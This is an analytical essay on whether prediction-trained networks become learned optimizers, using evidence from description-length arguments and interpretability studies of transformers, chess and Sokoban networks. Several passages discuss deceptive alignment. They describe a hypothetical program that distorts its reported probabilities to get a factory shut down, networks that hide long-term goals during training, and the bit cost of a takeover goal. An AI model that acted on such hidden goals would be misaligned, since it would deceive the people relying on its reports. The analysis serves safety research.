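$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p_1} + \log_2 \frac{1}{p_2} + \dots + \log_2 \frac{1}{p_N} \;\ge\; K(M) + K(D \mid M).$$

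The left side of the inequality is the length of the prequential code. The first term on the right is the complexity of the model, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the data once the model is known. The two sides can differ because a prequential code isn't always the best way to compress the data. The inequality also assumes that the learning rule itself takes almost no bits to describe. A learner can pick up a simple model from a few examples, so its predictions improve early and the total code length stays small. Training a network to predict the next item across many datasets therefore favours fitting a simple model to each dataset.

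To test this, Elmoznino and colleagues trained networks to predict unseen data points on 10,000 tasks with 1,000 points each, and tried them on 100 new tasks. Some tasks involved fitting straight-line relationships or sums of three sine waves, and others used an eight-digit version of Mastermind. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to reproduce points it had already seen, which rewards a good fit but not a simple model. The two did equally well when the input contained plenty of data. When it contained little, the network trained to predict unseen points did better, by a small margin on straight lines and a larger one on sine waves and Mastermind.

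It also beat ordinary networks trained from scratch on each dataset when data were scarce, but the ordinary networks did better at Mastermind when data were plentiful. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that an ordinary network can train for as long as necessary, while their transformer had to learn the code in a single pass.

They also tested GPT-4o, a large language model that OpenAI had trained on a huge variety of text, on Mastermind. It did worse than a baseline that only counted how often each reply had appeared so far. GPT-4o had to answer with two digits and no written reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about newer models that reason at length. But it counts against premise 3, because very varied training hadn't given the network one procedure that could learn this new task in a single pass.

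The prequential result favours algorithms that average over hypotheses. When tasks come from a known prior, the posterior predictive has the shortest expected code. Alice and Bob's rule is the posterior predictive for someone who starts out thinking every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The 1/8 is the denominator of Bayes' rule for the seven reports. A learner that adopted the best-fitting failure rate each week would be certain after one good week that the machine would never fail, so the first failure would take infinitely many bits to send.

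However, the result doesn't establish which algorithm a network uses to make its predictions. Two networks with identical predictions have the same code length, even if one uses an algorithm ten times as long. Training simplifies the model that a network fits to its input, where simplicity is measured relative to the network's own learning procedure. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that a complete description would have to add the length of that procedure. This length is negligible for a short hand-written program such as gradient descent, but it might not be for a trained transformer. They suggest that a further layer of training could make the learning procedure simple. Because Premise 1 is about the learning procedure, their result doesn't establish it.

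### The price of a goal

Suppose a network does search for good hypotheses. Under Premise 5, its objective concerns outcomes in the world, so we have to ask how many extra bits such an objective would take.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues used a calculation of this kind to address the worry that a theory in the Scientist AI's world model might explain the data while also containing a hidden goal. Each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, so ten bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would divide it by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. They expect elaborate goal-directed behaviour to take many more bits. They also expect a second penalty, because a network that used computation to plan a takeover would have less left for accurate prediction.

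A factor of 1,024 matters a great deal if two theories predict equally well, but a theory can make up for it by giving twice the probability to each of ten observations. A goal that distorts predictions puts a program at a further disadvantage. The program that reports 0.85 instead of 0.60 to get the factory shut down loses an average of 0.26 bits per question, or ten bits after 38 questions. A goal that never affected the answers given in training would avoid this loss, and only its length and the computation it used would count against it.

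The calculation concerns theories in the world model, whose priors depend on length because the designers chose them that way. Nobody sets such a prior on the algorithms in a network's weights, so the case for the network needs a separate argument. Bengio and colleagues gave one in 2026, based on how rare dangerous patterns of error would be. In their simplest case, the network's errors point in a random direction in a space with roughly one dimension for each query. If there are 10,000 dimensions and a disaster depends on 100 of them, then on average 1 per cent of the total squared error falls on those 100. By their formula, the probability of even 10 per cent falling there is below one in $10^{313}$. They add that starting the network with answers near even odds should help, because a dangerous network would have to assign a very low probability to harm.

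The estimate doesn't cover a single search routine that produces all these errors together, and such a routine might take few bits to specify. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger divides a network into a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective. He argues that any network that performs well on a demanding task needs the world model and the procedure, so differences in complexity come mainly from the objective. If the world model already represents gold coins, the network doesn't need to describe them again to pursue them. It only needs a pointer to the existing representation.

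Carlsmith estimates how few weights a goal could take up. Suppose a network with a trillion weights uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million weights. But a network that predicts people well has to represent such concepts anyway, so the relevant number is how many more weights it needs to turn one into a goal. Even if the network had $2^{50}$ concepts, or about $10^{15}$, it could give each a different 50-bit label. At one weight per bit, pointing to a concept by its label would take 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

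Under Bengio and colleagues' rule for theories, fifty bits would make a goal $10^{15}$ times less probable, though fifty bits are few beside a trillion weights. Whether they matter depends on why training favours short programs. If training favours them because they free up weights for other uses, saving fifty weights hardly helps. If it favours them because many more settings of the weights implement a short program, fifty bits make any particular goal extremely rare.

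Yet a network could be dangerous with any of a huge number of goals. If there are $2^{50}$ possible targets and specifying each one takes 50 bits, the number of targets cancels those 50 bits, leaving only the bits needed for the machinery that would make the network act on a target. Hubinger makes a related counting argument that a network with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training so that it could pursue that goal later, whereas very few networks have exactly the goal their developers intended.

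This argument is weaker for networks that only predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that deception saves bits only when the intended goal is complicated. Given a good world model, the goal of predicting accurately is "almost trivial to encode", so it can be about as short as the simplest long-term goal. But the network also has to represent where its data come from. Keeping many hypotheses about this and weighting them by Bayes' rule is simple, but it might lead the network to assume that it is inside a simulation, and ruling this out takes extra bits. A network with a long-term goal might avoid those bits by working out, as it runs, which assumption about the data best serves its goal.

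The pointer also accounts for only part of the description length. One participant in the forum discussion *we will select for “explicit search processes with simple objectives”* argues that the whole optimizer has to have a short description, not just its goal. Carlsmith adds that reasoning about when to hide a goal might take up additional weights. He also doubts that networks have a separate place for a goal. Sum-product and the regression formula have no such place, so a pointer in a network that ran them would have nothing to direct. Anyone who argues that goals take few bits to specify is therefore assuming much of what premise 4 was meant to show.

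### One routine for inference and planning

A network that had learned to search for hypotheses might use a search routine that takes a goal as an input, as Wentworth expects. The same routine could then look for the theory that best explains the vibration or for the answer most likely to keep the factory open. In that case, the description of the network's inference procedure would already include most of the machinery that planning needs.

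A network that predicts people may have machinery for long-term planning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that gradient descent could repurpose that machinery to choose the network's own outputs, especially if developers later trained the network with reinforcement learning.

Very small changes to a network can have large effects. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought a language model with eight billion weights to 91 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes (208 bits). Most of the ability was presumably there already, and the training drew it out. Donoway and colleagues call this eliciting a latent capability, as opposed to teaching a new one. However, Morris and colleagues needed reinforcement learning to do it with so few bits, since training on worked examples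 took changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The experiment also improved a skill without giving the model a new aim in the world, so it supports the claim that redirecting a network takes few bits but doesn't show that prediction training would redirect one.

Changing the objective might not be enough to turn a search for hypotheses into a plan. The two searches differ in other ways as well:

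| | Search for a hypothesis | Search for an answer that serves a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Theories of the vibration | Probabilities the network could report |
| What the network has to predict | The readings, given each theory | The managers' response to each report |
| Score | Prior times likelihood | How far the outcome serves the goal |

A network that can predict managers might already have most of the middle row, but it would have to apply that ability to its own possible answers and use the result to determine its output. Neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith estimates how many bits the connections for this would take. The little experimental evidence on redirecting a learned search is mixed. *Searching for Goals*, a study of a small reinforcement-learning agent in a simple game-like world, found reflexes that researchers could partly redirect to new goals, but no long-range reasoning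 that they could redirect.

One reader of *Risks from Learned Optimization* noted that a network that passes problems to an internal search routine contains an optimizer but need not be one itself. If the rest of the network only ever uses the routine to find good hypotheses, the routine's ability to accept other goals does no harm.

Premise 5 therefore doesn't follow from the pressure for short programs, although a shared routine could let a network satisfy it with little extra program length. The prediction loss doesn't reward a network for directing its search at the world, and it penalises any distorted answers that result during training. A goal that affected only answers outside training would escape that penalty. It might add too little length for the pressure for short programs to exclude it, but that alone wouldn't lead training to produce it.

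## What trained networks have been found to compute

Arguments about program length can narrow down what training might produce, but researchers must look inside trained networks to see what they actually compute. They have examined small transformers that predict from examples in their input, and networks that play games or write verse. The small transformers seem mostly to accumulate evidence and convert it into a forecast. In the game-playing networks, researchers have found representations of moves several turns ahead.

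### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Attention lets each item in a transformer's input use information from the others. In its simplest form, linear attention, a layer multiplies the current item by each earlier one to get a weight, then adds up the information attached to the earlier items in proportion to those weights. In the factory regression, loads of 1 and 2 tonnes gave vibrations of 2 and 3 millimetres, and the engineers want a prediction for 3 tonnes. The weights are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. The weighted sum of the vibrations is 3 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 24, and scaling it by 0.1 gives 2.4.

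One step of gradient descent gives the same number. Starting at zero with a step size of 0.1, it moves the slope to 0.8, which predicts 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. For any loads $x_i$, vibrations $y_i$, step size $\eta$ and new load $x$,

$$\Big(\eta \sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\, x \;=\; \eta \sum_i (x_i x)\, y_i.$$

The left side is the slope after one step, multiplied by the new load. The right side is what the attention layer computes.

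In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary training to predict the next item would lead transformers to learn gradient descent, as an earlier paper by the same group had shown for regression. They trained transformers on sequences of observations, penalising only the squared error of each prediction. In the simplest case, the sequences were generated by a linear rule that the network had to infer. A network with one linear attention layer learned weights that carry out a single gradient step almost exactly. For a six-layer version, the researchers found a formula that reproduced the network's behaviour almost perfectly, using 16 adjustable numbers in place of the 3,200 in each unit of the network.

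The evidence for standard transformers is less direct because their layers are more complicated. The first layer learned to store each observation with the one before it, which gave later layers a set of inputs paired with answers. As the input grew longer, the error of a seven-layer transformer fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the researchers' theoretical algorithm. They had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformer.

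Von Oswald and colleagues call this mesa-optimization, the term that Hubinger and colleagues had introduced for learned optimizers. The objective they attribute to the network is

$$L(\Phi) = \tfrac12 \sum_{t'} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2,$$

where the $s$ are observations already in the input and $\Phi$ is the linear rule that the network infers. This "mesa-objective" is the error on the examples supplied. It concerns fit to the evidence, and no term in it depends on what anyone does with the prediction.

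It is also debatable whether the network searches. The attention layer computes a weighted sum that equals a gradient step, but it never calculates $L$. In the theoretical algorithm for deeper networks, most layers transform the new input before the network applies the examples to it. For the factory, they would turn the load of 3 into 3/6 = 0.5, and the last step would then give 0.5 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 3) = 4.0. Each extra layer brings the network closer to that division by 6. With enough layers, the calculation is the direct formula for regression, which involves no trial and correction.

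Von Oswald and colleagues also tested how flexible the learned method was by giving the trained transformers ordinary regression problems, with inputs and answers alternating. The predictions improved with more examples but stayed worse than proper regression, because the first layer still paired every item with the next one. In the factory's data, it would pair the first load with its vibration, and then that vibration with the next, unrelated load. The transformers kept fitting the objective that had suited their training, although a different pairing would have given better answers.

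### From a list of tasks to a general method

A network that predicts well from examples may be relying on a list of the tasks in its training data. Suppose every machine in the training data had a slope of either 1 or 2, equally often. After the factory's two readings, Bayes' rule gives those slopes probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62, for an average slope of 1.62 and a prediction of 4.9 at 3 tonnes, compared with 4.0 under the bell-curve prior. The two-slope method is better for machines like those in training, but it can never estimate a slope above 2, even for a new machine with a slope of 5.

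In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared transformers with both methods. Their problems had eight slopes instead of one, and each input contained up to 16 examples. They varied how many different sets of slopes, or tasks, appeared in training. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer predicted like Bayes' rule applied to the list of training tasks, and did badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards those of the bell-curve prior. Training on more examples of the same tasks moved the network towards the list-based predictions when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards those of the bell-curve prior when it was above.

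This result counts against a simple Bayesian reading. Applying Bayes' rule to the list of training tasks gives the lowest possible training loss, and beyond about 64 tasks the transformer's loss was higher than that. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain what these networks learn. One could still call the network Bayesian, but with a broader prior than its training data justified.

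The experiment supports the part of the compression argument that predicts a general procedure. A list of 16,384 tasks contains 131,072 numbers, while the general method needs one formula. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold, and adding or widening layers raised it, as expected if limited capacity favours short methods. But the general method is regression, which a program can carry out directly, without search. The study compared only predictions, so it can't distinguish direct calculation from gradient descent.

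Developers of prior-fitted networks deliberately avoid the short list. They choose a prior over datasets, generate as many datasets as they need, much as the simulator did in the factory example, and train a network to fill in the missing answers. TabPFN, a well-known example, makes predictions about tables of data. Mittal and colleagues group prior-fitted networks with transformers that learn from examples in their input. They note that researchers have recovered algorithms such as gradient descent from such networks only under certain assumptions, and that it is unclear how far those findings generalise.

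### Networks checked against an exact posterior

Later experiments used problems with known exact answers. For example, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on a mixture of families of regression problems had a gap of less than 0.01 from the exact Bayesian predictor on 1,000 test inputs.

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built tasks with too many hypotheses for a network to memorise. In one, a secret code matches each of 20 symbols to a different partner, which allows about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible codes. After 12 pairs have appeared, eight partners remain for the next symbol, so each should get a probability of 1/8, an uncertainty of 3 bits. A transformer with 2.7 million weights matched the exact uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average.

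Another of their tasks is like tracking the hidden condition of a machine, which changes from hour to hour, from noisy sensor readings. There are five possible conditions and five possible readings. Each sequence begins with its own rules for how conditions change and produce readings, and the network has to report the probability of each condition. The exact solution is the forward algorithm, which is sum-product message passing along a chain, one reading at a time.

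The transformer was trained on sequences of 20 readings, where its average error in uncertainty was 0.000075 bits. The error was 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. This gradual increase suggests that the network had learned an update it could repeat. A variant without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits at 50 readings. So networks that give nearly the same answers at the training length can use methods that give very different answers on longer sequences.

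Agarwal and colleagues also swapped the labels of the hidden conditions. The network's errors hardly changed, as one would expect if the network had no built-in bias toward any condition.

The design of the network mattered too, since varied data and the right loss were not enough to produce a good inference procedure. A plain feedforward network of similar size, with neither attention nor memory, failed on both tasks. An LSTM, an older type of network with memory, tracked which partners had already appeared in the code task but couldn't track a changing machine. Mamba, a newer type, tracked the machine better than a transformer of comparable size but had more trouble retrieving stored pairs.

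Researchers call the probabilities of the hidden conditions a belief state, and have looked for it in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Agarwal and colleagues found that the activations in Mamba's last layer formed five clusters, one for each condition, and that position within a cluster varied with the posterior's certainty. A simple linear formula, called a probe, could also estimate the posterior's uncertainty from a transformer's activations. A follow-up, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), looks for the same patterns in large language models. It reports that in the small networks, a single direction accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the variation in one set of last-layer activations and tracked the network's uncertainty. Such patterns show that a network keeps a summary of its posterior, but a sampler or a search for the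 best hypothesis could keep one too.

The most demanding comparison is in *Learning Source Structure*, where Feder and Urbanke (2026) used Bayes' rule to predict a transformer's mistakes. They trained transformers on long sequences from an alphabet of 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of values that changed independently. Then they shuffled the symbols without changing the network's weights, so the values it read off were no longer independent. A Bayesian predictor that can't give up the assumption of independence will keep losing information however much it sees, and they calculated this lasting loss at 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's loss was 2.309 bits, compared with 2.299 for the exact Bayesian predictor on the same sequences.

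They also changed the rules partway through a sequence. Bayes' rule implies that changing the rules for both values should increase the loss twice as much as changing the rule for one. The predicted extra loss was 0.345 bits, and the measured extra loss was 0.350 bits.

Smaller networks fell short when the structure was harder to find. In one task, each symbol's pair of values changed from sequence to sequence, so the network had to work out the pairing within each sequence. Two-layer transformers ended with extra losses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits, close to the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040, compared with 0.038 for the exact predictor.

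Feder and Urbanke caution that matching the loss of Bayes' rule doesn't prove that a network computes a posterior. They propose a testable mechanism in which attention selects and adds up the relevant counts and later layers turn them into a forecast. For a coin, the network would count heads and tails and then apply a formula learned in training. This would be an inference procedure without search. They expect the match with Bayes' rule to break down where the training data aren't fresh draws from a stable family of sources, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. Ordinary text may well not be drawn that way either.

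### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, and the search program uses these probabilities to choose which moves to explore. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and examined the network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, to find out whether it looks ahead by itself.

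The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network didn't. Leela keeps separate activations for each square, so they could replace one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect. In one middle layer, the effect was equivalent to lowering the chance of the correct move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For the most influential unrelated square, it was equivalent to a fall from 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

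One unit in the twelfth layer often carried information from the square of a future move back to the square of the immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this unit to zero reduced the network's chance of choosing the correct move by at least as much as a drop from 50 per cent to 18 per cent. A probe could also identify the player's best future move with 92 per cent accuracy.

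These tests show that the network uses information about a good line of play, but not that it compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) adds evidence that it considers more than one. The network looked ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and this seemed to be near its limit. We would expect some limit of this kind because a transformer has a fixed number of layers for carrying out a search.

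Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may output a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the network's choice of move after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The same signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles, and nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate. But the last layers shifted towards safe play, and 87 per cent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the activations to give the opponent's threats less weight, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

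Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the training target caused these mistakes. Developers train Leela to reproduce how often its search program explores each move. On these puzzles the program would have spent 93 per cent of its exploration on the correct move, so the target was right. They suggest that cautious play worked well in ordinary training games and carried over to positions where it was a mistake. The learned search was thus one of several influences on the output, so the network is a less thorough optimizer than the evidence of look-ahead alone would suggest.

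### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Researchers have studied a network with 1.29 million weights that learned the game from rewards, without any planning routine or model of the game. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step. Unlike a transformer, the network applies the same layers repeatedly before each move and carries activations over to the next move. Vendrov thought the argument from recursion required such a loop.

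In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read from the network, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Together, the probes' outputs formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. The researchers could steer the network into following new routes by editing the existing ones.

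An overlapping group had reached a similar result in a study first posted the year before. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. The network also solved more levels when it had time to compute before its first move, and had learned to pace in circles to gain that time. The researchers distinguished having a plan from searching, which requires generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found no representation of a plan's value, and concluded with low confidence that the network didn't search in this sense.

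A year later, some of the same researchers traced the method down to individual weights and changed their view. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that groups of activations store the routes. Erasing what 59 of these groups had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to 37 other groups cut it by 10.5 per cent. Small blocks of weights extend a route by one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the route and removes its last few steps. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

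Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from this that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and they contrast their network with transformers that minimise a regression loss. The network chooses between routes using a quantity that resembles a value, with positive signals starting at targets and negative ones at obstacles. Because that quantity concerns outcomes in the game, the network is goal-directed in roughly the way a chess engine is, and only within the game.

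The learned objective also differs slightly from the reward. Training penalised every step, but the values the network assigns to routes don't account for their length. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless here, but it is a real example of the kind Hubinger and colleagues illustrated with red doors.

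### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Some language models plan ahead, even though they learn mainly by predicting text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a representation as a plan if it causes a particular later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it rather than "a". In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, this ability grew with size. When completing rhyming couplets, models often chose a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

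Other researchers disagree about how widespread such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of it in even the smallest models examined, and found that adding a suitable pattern to the activations could change the planned rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes could detect the coming rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line in all three model families they studied, and more accurately in larger models. But replacing the activations at that point changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. All the others kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with. A probe can thus detect information about later output that the network isn't using at that point.

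Planning a rhyme also helps a model predict the words before it, because human poets choose those words with the rhyme in mind. The planned word might therefore be only a forecast of what a poet would write. Changing the planned word and seeing a different rhyme doesn't rule this out, because changing a forecast would have the same effect.

### Predicting answers and choosing actions

The clearest evidence of learned look-ahead comes from networks trained to choose good actions. Leela learns to copy how a search program rates possible moves, and the Sokoban player is rewarded for finishing levels. In the networks trained to report probabilities, researchers found running totals, belief states and what may be steps of gradient descent on the supplied examples. One would expect roughly this pattern if a network learns search when its task is to find the best of many options.

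However, the studies weren't designed to test that explanation, and the two groups of networks differ in much more than their targets. To compare a network with an exact posterior, researchers need a problem whose posterior they can calculate, which usually means one that a short direct method can solve. A network has little need to search on such a problem. If the researchers had used something like the factory controller, whose displayed code allows only one of a million settings, a network might have had to search to predict well. Chess and Sokoban, by contrast, are standard tests of planning, and the researchers who studied those networks were looking for plans.

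The two kinds of training target are hard to separate in Leela. The layers that help it choose a move also feed a second output, which predicts the result of the game. Predicting who will win is inference, but it can depend on detecting a checkmate two moves away, so either target could have produced the look-ahead.

A fairer experiment would train identical networks on the same chess positions. One would learn to name the best move, another to estimate how likely a typical player is to make a particular move, and a third to predict the result of the game. If only the first developed look-ahead, that would be good evidence that the training target matters. If the network predicting the result developed it too, the difficulty of the problem would be a better explanation.

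### Changing the objective

To show directly that a network is an optimizer, researchers would have to find the objective inside it, change that objective, and check whether the output becomes the best one under the new objective. The network should have to work out the new output, because otherwise the change might only have inserted a stored answer.

Changing a program's objective would have different effects on the three factory programs that report on the machine's vibration. The program that applies Bayes' rule and outputs 0.60 has no objective to change. The program that returns the most probable theory scores each theory by prior times likelihood. Removing the prior from that score should make it switch from the first theory to the second, which has the highest likelihood at 0.28. The program that outputs 0.85 does so because its objective favors a shutdown. Reversing that objective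 should make it report a probability low enough to keep the line running. This test would therefore show whether a program searches and, if it does, whether its objective concerns the evidence or the world.

When trying to change a network's objective, it is easy to change something else. The Sokoban experiments edited the network's planned routes but not its objective. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed in 2024 that after they stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed that. This suggests that something besides the plan was directing the network toward a solution. Moving a target in the network's activations would come closer to changing the objective, but it might only change the network's information about where the target is. An edit to the objective could instead make the goal to keep boxes away from targets. If the network then planned sensible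 routes for doing that, the case for a learned optimizer would be very strong.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tried a related method on the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated a grid. The researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from a run in which the goal was elsewhere, and checked whether its next move changed. In a control where the best move should have stayed the same, the model's move did not change in any of the 144 cases. But like moving a target in Sokoban, replacing these activations changes the goal's location without changing what counts as a goal.

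Researchers also have to measure whether a changed output is better for the new objective. *ManipScope* (2026) describes a robot experiment in which researchers replaced the controller's internal representation of the near future with one from a task with a different goal. The commands to the robot's joints changed by 0.030 radians on average, about a third as much as when the researchers changed the whole instruction. But the position that the commands called for was only 0.56 millimetres closer to the new goal relative to the old one, and the margin of error included zero. Changing the whole instruction gave a shift of 2.5 millimetres.

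Probes can also mislead researchers who are looking for a network's objective. *Before the Choice* (2026) set out to test whether language models represent where an unchosen path through a small graph would end. In a check of 300 trial problems, the answer always matched the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by picking up that number. The researchers replaced the target before examining any activations.

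A negative result could also mislead. Leela's final layers can override the result of a correct search, so changing its look-ahead's objective might have little effect on the move it plays. A network may also contain no complete objective to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a hypothetical mouse that learns to find cheese by looking for something yellow. Its behaviour is directed at cheese, but a researcher looking for a representation of cheese in its brain would find only a representation of yellow.

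Behavioural tests can help with such cases. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a standard test from animal psychology, in which experimenters move the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, it was probably pursuing the water, but if it keeps going there, it was probably following a habit.

For an inference system, the equivalent would be to change the consequences of its answers without changing the evidence. Suppose the factory's managers announce that they are raising the threshold for shutting down the line from 0.8 to 0.9. The program that chooses its answers to cause a shutdown has to raise its answer from 0.85 to above 0.9, while the one that applies Bayes' rule still reports 0.60.

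## How a query or a computing budget can supply an objective

A program that applies Bayes' rule gives the same answer however it will be used, but some questions can turn the program into a planner. Suppose engineers describe two possible repairs to a machine and ask which one they will probably have made, given that the machine is still running in a week. They haven't made either repair yet, so the answer amounts to advice. The program has to give more weight to whichever repair makes that outcome more likely. This objective comes from the question, and the program doesn't keep it after answering.

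### Inferring an action from its success

Someone planning a day could try out sequences of actions in a mental model of the world, one after another, or she could assume that the day will go well and infer which actions make that assumption most plausible. Researchers call the second method planning as inference. In *Planning as inference*, Botvinick and Toussaint (2012) suggested that brains may plan this way.

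Suppose the two repairs are equally likely beforehand. Tightening the bearing keeps the machine running 90 per cent of the time, and replacing the belt does so 30 per cent of the time. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each product by their total gives posterior probabilities of 75 per cent for the bearing and 25 per cent for the belt. This is the same calculation as in the worn bearing example, except that it conditions on the repair succeeding instead of on the alarm ringing.

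An engineer who picked a repair at random with these probabilities would succeed 75 per cent of the time, whereas always tightening the bearing would succeed 90 per cent. Botvinick and Toussaint describe closing this gap by using the result as the new starting probabilities and conditioning on success again. Each round triples the odds in favour of tightening the bearing, from 3:1 to 9:1 to 27:1. After five rounds in all, they are 243:1, or 99.6 per cent, which is much like the effect of lowering a sampler's temperature. With enough repetition, the procedure converges on the policy that earns the most reward.

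The program need not list plans and compare them to do this. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* proposes that a network of neurons could represent each future moment and settle into a sequence of actions that fits both the goal and the constraints. Sequential search adapts easily to new surroundings but is slow when a decision is due. In a familiar setting, a settling network could instead evaluate many possible futures in parallel. A system could therefore be goal-directed for the length of a query without searching in the 2019 sense.

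In the factory, the engineers supply the objective by entering "the machine is still running" as if they had observed it. They could enter any other outcome the model has a variable for, including harmful ones. When they remove this condition, the probability of each of the two repairs returns to 50 per cent.

### Why conditioning on success favours gambles

Most decisions involve degrees of success. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, handles them by adding a yes-or-no variable for each step that marks the step as "optimal". The probability of a yes is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward at that step. Conditioning on a yes at every step gives

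$$P(\text{trajectory} \mid \text{all steps optimal}) \;\propto\; P(\text{trajectory}) \times e^{\text{total reward}},$$

where a trajectory is a whole sequence of actions and events. If every action has a predictable result, the most probable trajectory is also the one with the highest reward.

Chance makes the method go wrong. Suppose one option gives a utility of 2 for certain, and another gives 4 or −4 with equal chance. The certain option gets a weight of $e^2 = 7.39$. The gamble gets the average of $e^4 = 54.60$ and $e^{-4} = 0.02$, which is 27.31. If the two options were equally likely beforehand, the gamble ends up with 78.7 per cent of the probability, although its expected utility is 0. (A weight above 1 can't be a probability, but subtracting 4 from every utility removes that problem and leaves the percentages unchanged.)

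The mistake is to treat good luck as part of the plan. The gamble has a 50 per cent chance of coming up 4, but the probability that it did is 99.97 per cent given that the engineers took it and things went well. Judging lottery tickets by asking how lottery winners got their money would be misleading in the same way. Levine explains that the calculation in effect lets the agent control chance events as well as its own actions, at some penalty.

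Levine corrects this by holding the probabilities of chance events at their true values and letting only the action probabilities vary. The program then maximizes the expected reward plus the entropy of the action choice. This weights the two options by $e^2 = 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, so the program chooses the certain option 88.1 per cent of the time. The entropy term accounts for the remaining 11.9 per cent, which shrinks as the temperature falls. Levine shows that this is still a form of variational inference, in which the program looks for the closest match to the original posterior among distributions that keep the true chance probabilities.

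A perfectly accurate inference system would still answer 78.7 per cent to the original question, because that is the correct conditional probability. The answer would be bad advice only because the engineers had asked the wrong question. They would do better to ask how likely each outcome is under each option and work out the expected utilities themselves.

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, argue that planning under uncertainty is a separate type of inference. Ordinary inference sums over both actions and chance events. Finding the most probable explanation maximizes over both. Planning has to maximize over policies but average over chance, and a policy, unlike a fixed list of actions, can respond to events as they happen. All these types fit the variational framework and differ only in their entropy terms. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues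 score a policy with total reward $R$ by

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda R}\right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the appetite for risk. The certain option scores 2 whatever the value of $\lambda$. The gamble scores 3.31 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.78 at $\lambda = 0.1$, and its score approaches its expected utility of 0 as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The choice switches to the certain option when $\lambda$ drops below about 0.3. So inference can reproduce expected-utility maximization exactly, but somebody has to put in the maximization over policies and choose $\lambda$. The other types of inference that researchers had used for planning are adequate only where little depends on chance.

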